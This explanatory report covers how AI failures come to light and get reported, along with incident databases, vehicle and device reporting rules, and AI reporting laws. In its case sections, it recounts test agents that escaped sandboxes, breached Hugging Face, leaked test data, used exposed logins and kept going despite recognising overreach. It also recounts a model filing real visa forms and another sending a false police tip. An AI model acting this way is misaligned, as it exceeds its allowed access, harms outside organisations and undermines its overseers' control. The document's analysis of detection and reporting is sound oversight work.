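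In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service. The people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

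Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

The intruding agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test material into a public dataset. The models also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. OpenAI's own customers were not affected.

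OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

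The security firm CrowdStrike helped to check OpenAI's findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report.

OpenAI (2026) first called the more capable model "pre-release" in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. A week later, as the investigation continued, the company added that it had never intended to release the model.

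### Visa applications on a live website

Anthropic admits in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because they asked it not to, so many of the details come from the press.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was given the task of filling in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the US State Department's live website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department said that it had processed none of them and that its systems had not been compromised.

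Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times*'s description of Anthropic's agents as "acting on their own". That is accurate in that nobody told the model to use the real site, but it had been assigned to fill in a visa form, and its mistake was to continue after the practice version became unavailable. In a separate test, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder.

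Anthropic's staff found the applications while reviewing records of the tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that Anthropic notified officials in early October. Cross reports that the company's audit began in July. If both are right, the model submitted 19 of the 20 applications after the audit had begun.

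One possible reason is that Anthropic had been looking for something else. In July it searched its security tests for cases in which models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, according to Fortune (2026). A model that was allowed to use the web and then submitted the wrong form would not fit that description. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

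Anthropic believes the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, and the State Department's statement supports that for the visa forms. Still, an official might have had to deal with the applications, and a false murder tip can waste police time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of failure | In a released product? | Main basis for what is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Unintended behaviour towards users | Yes | OpenAI's admission |
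| Self-harm lawsuits | Alleged harm over many conversations | Yes | Families' allegations, which OpenAI disputes |
| Grok's images | Misuse | Yes | The images themselves |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Alleged bias | Yes | Claims in a lawsuit |
| Hugging Face breach | Unauthorised actions during a test | No | OpenAI's admission, with outside investigations |
| Visa applications | Unauthorised actions during a test | No | Anthropic's admission, with details from the press |

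The last two cases affected other organisations, although no customer was using the systems involved. A reporting scheme limited to released products would miss both. It would never have covered the main model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI didn't plan to release that model. A scheme meant to protect outsiders would have to cover a system as soon as it can affect them, which may be months before launch.

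The incidents the companies admit to also varied greatly in length. The table includes the break-ins at three organisations during Anthropic's security tests. Anthropic dates the earliest break-in to April 2026.

| Incident | Start or first known sign | Discovery or correction | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Release began on 24 April 2025 | Previous version restored by 29 April | 5 days |
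| Hugging Face breach | Staff saw warning signs in late May 2026 | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's break-ins | April 2026 | Review in July | 3 months |
| Visa applications | May 2026 | Officials notified in early October | 5 months |

OpenAI corrected the only failure in a released product much faster than either company dealt with the failures in testing. One likely reason is that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and could complain, while few people were watching the tests. Four incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and the dates don't all measure the same thing. A slow harm such as dependence could go unnoticed in a popular product for much longer than five days.

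### What a case can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The breach in July 2026 showed that models under test may break into another company's systems to cheat, which someone could reasonably have doubted before then.

Cases also help identify the point at which someone could have prevented the harm, which a failure rate would not reveal. With GPT-4o, that point was the decision to ignore the testers' unease. At OpenAI in May 2026, it was when one team's observations should have reached the people responsible for security. Publishing a case can also help other companies find their own failures, as when Anthropic reviewed its security tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

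The causes are less certain when the evidence comes from one side. The Raines' lawyers and OpenAI's lawyers each chose passages that support their own claims. Early reports may also leave out important facts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary of the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't mention that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

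Cases like these cannot show how common such failures are. They became public because a family sued, a company chose to disclose a mistake or the effects were too visible to hide. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants without anyone noticing may produce no case at all. If one chatbot has led to ten lawsuits and another to none, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have more users.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the amount of use in which they occurred. Anthropic's review of its security tests is unusual in having both. Fortune reports that the company found three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. But that rate covers only the kind of failure the review was looking for, in tests without the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about customers' use. For the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published the number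 of weekly users but not how many people received harmful answers.

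## Incident databases and mandatory reporting for cars and medical devices

One case can't show how common a failure is, and a large collection of cases doesn't automatically produce a failure rate either. Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind, mostly from the news. For driverless cars and medical devices, American regulators instead require companies to report certain events, and these reports come much closer to providing a failure rate.

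### How the AI collections work

The AI Incident Database is a public index of harms and near harms involving AI. According to TIME, it relies on crowd-sourced news coverage and combines several reports of the same event into one incident. On 21 September 2026, the highest incident number was 1,697. In one recent entry, a medical note-taking tool falsely recorded that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

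The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. It covers incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Less than four weeks earlier, the OECD had listed about 18,935 entries, so the monitor was growing by roughly 29 a day. At that rate, it adds as many entries in two months as the AI Incident Database has numbered in its history.

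Automation accounts for much of the difference. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, a model compares the new event with similar ones already in the monitor to avoid listing it twice.

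### Why rising counts do not prove rising risk

TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. But people were also using AI much more, and ChatGPT's weekly audience alone nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter. Neither collection records the amount of use, so neither provides enough information to calculate a rate.

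Press attention also affects the counts. TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that attention to some kinds of harm grew while attention to others came and went or declined. A reporter can easily write about a deepfake of a named person, but biased rejections by a hiring tool often go unnoticed. So the collections probably miss more bias than fraud, and a rise in reported fraud doesn't show that fraud has become the larger problem.

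Entry dates can mislead too. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. The news report dates from October 2022. Counting incidents by entry date would put this one four years too late.

The OECD's entries for 4 and 5 December 2026 show how hard it is to decide what counts as one event. A South Korean student's use of AI to cheat in exams counts as one event, and so does a year of AI-assisted fraud across Brazil, with losses of up to 57.8 billion reais. The hazards include a warning from the head of MI6, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Two separate entries describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event,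 so a scandal that stays in the news for a month could produce several entries.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though the total has risen. This is a useful correction, but neither figure measures the rate of harm. The share would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

These collections are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital about to buy a note-taking tool can look up how such tools have failed elsewhere.

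### Can news reports show whether companies monitor their systems?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether companies were monitoring their systems when something went wrong. They started with 1,365 records and kept the 1,123 relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and two rounds of manual review reduced the sample to 480.

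Software searched the reports and records for evidence that companies had followed the European Union's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In 77.1% of the incidents, the software found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings had revealed the others.

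The 77.1% is not the share of companies that broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody could have breached it in 2021. The Act's monitoring duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the published percentages for that duty cover all 480 incidents, regardless of location or type of system. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company can't breach it.

A news report that doesn't mention monitoring is also weak evidence that there was none. A journalist writing about a chatbot's dangerous advice has little reason to describe the company's logging system. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this and have a separate category for insufficient evidence. But they say the incidents they class as non-compliant show "no evidence" of monitoring, which makes the two categories hard to tell apart. They have not yet compared the software's labels with legal experts' judgements.

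The most hopeful result from Mumtaz and colleagues is that companies seemed to do much better when they found the problem themselves. In 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents, the company at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Part of this difference comes from the method. The software scored monitoring by looking for certain keywords and at how the incident came to light, so an incident detected by internal monitoring was likely to score well. The researchers warn that the companies in this small group may have been better run, but that warning doesn't address the circular scoring.

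The 5% figure is also a poor guide to how many problems companies find, because they seldom tell the press about faults they have already fixed. Excluding misuse may have lowered the figure further, because developers' own investigators find a good deal of it and publish some of what they find in threat reports. The study does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure other than deliberate misuse becomes public, someone outside the company has usually found it.

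### Crash reports for driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its current rule, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named manufacturers and operators. It covers fully automated systems and the more common driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive driver.

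A crash is any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The company must report it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. The deadline is five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag opens, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Less serious crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000.

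Under the order, a newspaper article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice of a crash, even if the company hasn't verified it, so companies can't easily claim that they didn't know. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The order covers prototypes on public roads as well as released products.

The number of crash reports can't show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may also report more crashes, and so look less safe, than one that waits for owners to call. This difference in reporting matters most for driver-assistance systems, because most cars with these systems are privately owned and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash.

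Changes to the rules also affect crash totals, so comparisons before and after a change need care. Since June 2025 manufacturers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports criticised. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway. The amendments cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

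### Waymo's crash rates

The driverless taxi company Waymo voluntarily publishes the missing mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company divides the crashes it has reported to NHTSA by this mileage and compares the result with the crash rate for human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
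|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records and estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars operate. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of them to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The figure for airbags doesn't include that adjustment and is just as favourable.

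The serious injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars are there. The order defines a crash as an impact, so none of these rates include cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance or enters a closed road without hitting anything.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, similarly found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study used nearly 50 million miles of driving and crash records up to December 2024.

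Counting every reported crash would make Waymo's cars look more than three times as dangerous as human drivers. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, companies had reported 736 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles. Dividing that by 50 million miles gives almost 15 crashes per million miles. But IIHS judged that people would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police, and 64 counted towards the driverless rate. In 41% of the impacts that Waymo has to report, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

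Results for individual cities also depend on the choice of comparison. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes over a longer period. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS may also understate Waymo's advantage, because it counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report but only the human drivers' crashes that were actually reported.

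Carrier Management (2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that "the present data collection system isn't good enough". Waymo's safety record is unusually well documented because the company publishes its mileage. NHTSA's order does not require companies to do this, so a competitor with a worse record could withhold its mileage.

### Reports on medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

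Medical device reports have long gone into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates and planned to add device reports by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system makes reports easier to search and compare but doesn't change what companies must report.

Making the reports easier to compare could mislead people, because they were never meant for comparison. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to calculate or compare rates of harm, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

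Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found only 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, accounted for 594 of these. They are not necessarily the most dangerous devices, since they may have had more users or more conscientious manufacturers.

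The reports also contained little of the information needed to investigate an AI system. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Two reports concerned deaths, but the people who filed them did not blame the device. One reported injury followed a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Someone who counted deaths and injuries without reading the descriptions would have blamed the software for all three.

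Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from recalls instead. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, they studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries.

| Where the team found reports or notices | Devices | Recalled |
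|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with reports were far more likely to have a recall, so the reports contain useful information. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. The team matched records by manufacturer and device name and could have missed some. They recorded whether a device had any reports, not whether the reports came before the recall, so some reports may have resulted from the recall. Still, a regulator that waited for such reports would probably have missed many of the problems that led to recalls.

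Testing before release matters for medical devices too. MedTech Dive reported on a 2025 study in which about 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation. Lead author Tinglong Dai said the vast majority of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, which most AI devices don't need for authorisation.

### Why gradual and unequal failures go unrecorded

MAUDE was designed for events that happen to one patient, such as a broken implant, but many AI failures appear only across a large group. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong that no individual patient's report could reveal.

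The same is true of gradual loss of accuracy. A model may become less reliable because the hospital starts to treat older patients, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes. It gives more wrong answers, but each one looks like an ordinary mistake. Even a useless device may generate no reports, because busy doctors can ignore it.

Unequal performance is just as hard to detect from incident reports. Suppose an AI tool detects 90% of skin cancers on lighter skin and 70% on darker skin. A doctor who learns of one missed cancer can't tell whether the patient's skin colour had anything to do with it. MAUDE has a field for the patient's race, but even if reporters always filled it in, the FDA would know only how many missed cancers they had reported in each group, not how many patients in each group the tool had examined correctly.

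Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data and conditions of use, along with checks of how well it performs in different groups. This would help only if manufacturers could get the necessary information from hospitals. The audit of Epic's sepsis model, for example, depended on the Michigan hospital's records.

### What drug reports add

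The system for drug side effects is older and much larger, but it has a similar weakness, because someone has to suspect the drug before reporting it. A patient may not mention a headache, and a doctor may blame a new symptom on the illness being treated. The number of reports therefore depends on how readily people suspect the drug as well as on how dangerous it is. If two drugs each harm 1,000 people, and doctors report 5% of cases for the familiar one but 20% for one that has been in the news, the FDA will receive 50 reports about the first and 200 about the second.

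For this reason the FDA treats the reports as possible warnings, not measurements. Before the 2026 reform, it received about six million a year across all the products it regulates. The FDA explains that American law requires it to screen the drug reports and publish possible signs of serious risk. A cluster of an unusual illness among people taking the same drug can justify an investigation even when most cases go unreported.

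Reports about chatbots could work the same way, but they would reveal some harms better than others. A rare and distinctive failure, such as a chatbot telling users they are prophets, would stand out, but a small increase in loneliness probably wouldn't, because many people are already lonely and few would think to blame the software.

### What makes reports informative

None of these systems combines everything needed to calculate a failure rate and act on it.

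| | Event to report | Amount of use recorded | Duty to report | Authority able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Any harm or near harm involving AI | No | No | No |
| OECD monitor | Any actual or plausible harm | No | No | No |
| NHTSA's crash order | Defined types of crash | No, though Waymo publishes its mileage | Yes | Yes |
| FDA's device reports | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | No | Yes | Yes |

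A precise definition makes incidents comparable. An airbag either opens or doesn't, so Waymo's critics and supporters can count the same events. "Harm from AI" has no such boundary, so a case of exam cheating and a national wave of fraud can each count as one incident.

The denominator mattered even more for Waymo, because the same crash reports could make its cars look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. A chatbot company could publish its number of conversations, as Waymo publishes its miles. That would be a good start, but a conversation about a recipe carries less risk than one about suicide, just as a quiet street carries less risk than a busy junction, so useful rates would need separate denominators for different kinds of use.

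Mandatory reporting captures events that no newspaper would cover, but companies don't always comply. According to RAPS, a study of late medical device reports found that three manufacturers were responsible for 54.8% of them. Companies can also report only what they know about, so mandatory reporting works best for companies that already monitor their products well.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the reports. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and have unsafe cars repaired or taken off the road, while the editors of the AI Incident Database can only publish what they find. An agency also has to use its legal powers, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring audits showed.

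## Which failures the reporting laws cover

The American order on driverless cars defines a crash, specifies which companies must report one and sets a deadline. The rules for AI in general are newer and less strict. Most apply only to certain systems or only after severe harm, and several are voluntary.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | What it asks for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
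| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, with little practical effect before December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring of each system in use | Continuous |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law, with little practical effect before December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
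| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | A detailed way to comply with Article 55 | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Law, in effect from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |
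| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Demand from the White House, with no clear basis in law | AI developers | Disclosure of incidents involving their models | Immediately |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary guidance | Developers that train and test AI agents | Investigation and sharing of incidents and near misses | No legal deadline |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |

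### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act classes certain uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to collect and analyse evidence of how it performs in use. This is a form of post-market surveillance, in which a company must systematically gather evidence on a product's safety after sale and act on it. The provider must follow a written plan. The EU has dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the plan, and the European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template instead.

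Article 73 requires the same companies to report serious incidents. In the wording that Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
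- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, it must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

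Neither article has much effect yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers only parts of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the delayed part, so in practice providers probably have nothing to monitor or report under Articles 72 and 73 until December 2027.

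The Act will apply to systems already on sale by then only if their design changes significantly, and this exemption also covers new copies of those systems. A recruiting tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside a tool would count as a significant change.

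The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias by letting companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under the law, this permission creates no duty to look for bias in most systems. National equality bodies can also obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act, which could help them investigate a complaint.

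### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it includes a duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year.

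The Act doesn't define "undue delay". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains more precise instructions for companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code agree to report within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to check news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems, which should help developers learn what happened after a model gave an answer.

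BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days as the Code's time limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code is less precise about what companies must report, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for a serious incident among the questions the Code leaves open. Developers can also ignore the Code and show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

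### State laws in America

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The usual deadline in New York and Illinois will be 72 hours when their laws take effect in 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The shorter deadline won't make more kinds of failure reportable, because the three laws use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

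When a developer does have to report, it needs to provide little more than the date and a short summary. A state official reading the report would learn that something serious had happened, but little about why.

### Federal measures in autumn 2026

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report when its models break out of a test environment. The White House has relied on pressure and voluntary commitments instead. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its model had submitted, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing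 a reporting process. Companies that want government contracts may well comply, but they would still decide what counts as an incident.

A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator has set. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

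The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, to find the root cause of an incident, and to strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They also offer channels for sharing reports. Their definition is the only one in these American measures that would clearly cover the visa applications, which injured nobody and involved no hacking. But it excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, and it does not cover bias or a chatbot's effect on its users.

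Six companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. An auditor may find incidents that a company has missed or concealed, but hiring one doesn't create a duty to report them.

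### Five failures under these rules

The table applies the rules to five failures as if each happened in December 2026.

| Failure | Closest rule | Where it escapes | Must anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | EU Article 73, as a breach of fundamental rights | The rules for recruitment tools start in December 2027, and older tools are exempt unless redesigned | No |
| Flattering chatbot update | EU Article 55, if someone suffers serious harm | Flattery is not itself a listed harm | Only if serious harm follows |
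| Fraud using a chatbot | EU Article 55, as serious harm to property | Losses are spread over many victims, and the developer may not learn of them | Probably not |
| Breach of another company during testing | EU Article 55, and the voluntary federal practices | State laws require injury, huge damage or dangerous deception | Disputed in the EU, and apparently not in California |
| Slow growth of emotional dependence | EU Article 55, as serious harm to health | No single event starts the deadline, and the cause is hard to prove | Probably not |

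The biased hiring tool is the most likely to come under a reporting law later. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 would limit reports on fundamental rights to significant, large-scale interference. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists discriminatory recruitment among the examples that would qualify.

Even then, the provider would have to know about the bias. Pymetrics missed the bias in its tools by pooling applications for all positions. A European company that analysed its data the same way could honestly report nothing. The monitoring that Article 72 requires would therefore matter more than the incident reports, if the company's monitoring plan compared groups within each job.

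A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system merely because some users ask it for help with serious decisions. If OpenAI released its flattering update today, Article 55 would require a report only if the flattery led to one of the listed harms, for example by worsening a user's psychosis until they needed hospital treatment, and the company found out about it. Otherwise, OpenAI could release the update to hundreds of millions of people and withdraw it five days later without having to explain it to any regulator.

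The reporting laws also cover fraud poorly. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to cheat 1,000 people out of €500 each. The €500,000 loss might count as serious harm to property, but the victims would complain to their banks or the police, and the developer would see only the chatbot's polite emails about unpaid invoices. In America, the loss would be far below the states' $1 billion threshold. The federal practices wouldn't apply either, because the chatbot did what its user asked.

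The EU has gone beyond reporting for one kind of misuse. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report. A company in the position of Grok's developer, xAI, would therefore have to respond to a victim's complaint, although the ban doesn't require a report to a regulator.

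The reporting laws cover emotional dependence least well. If someone gradually stops seeing friends over six months, there is no single moment when the company would become aware of an incident. OpenAI chose to publish an estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened attachment, but none of the rules in the first table clearly required it to tell a regulator.

A death is easier to recognise, but companies may dispute the cause. In the lawsuits over self-harm, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible, and a company in that position has a reason not to tell a regulator that a link was likely. The Commission has tried to reduce this reluctance by making clear, as act legal reports, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may still be reluctant, because a claimant's lawyer would presumably want to read the report.

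### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of Hugging Face was the kind of event people had in mind when they called for reporting laws. But California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena examined California's definition shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and it requires all three of its conditions to be met.

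The models must first have used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's models got round its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means to finish the task, without hiding anything. OpenAI later reported that some agents had recognised they were going too far and carried on. That makes deception somewhat easier to argue, although knowingly breaking a rule is different from concealing the breach.

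The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The incident arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack and did not expect them to attack a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. The breach did limited damage, far short of mass casualties. Better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models.

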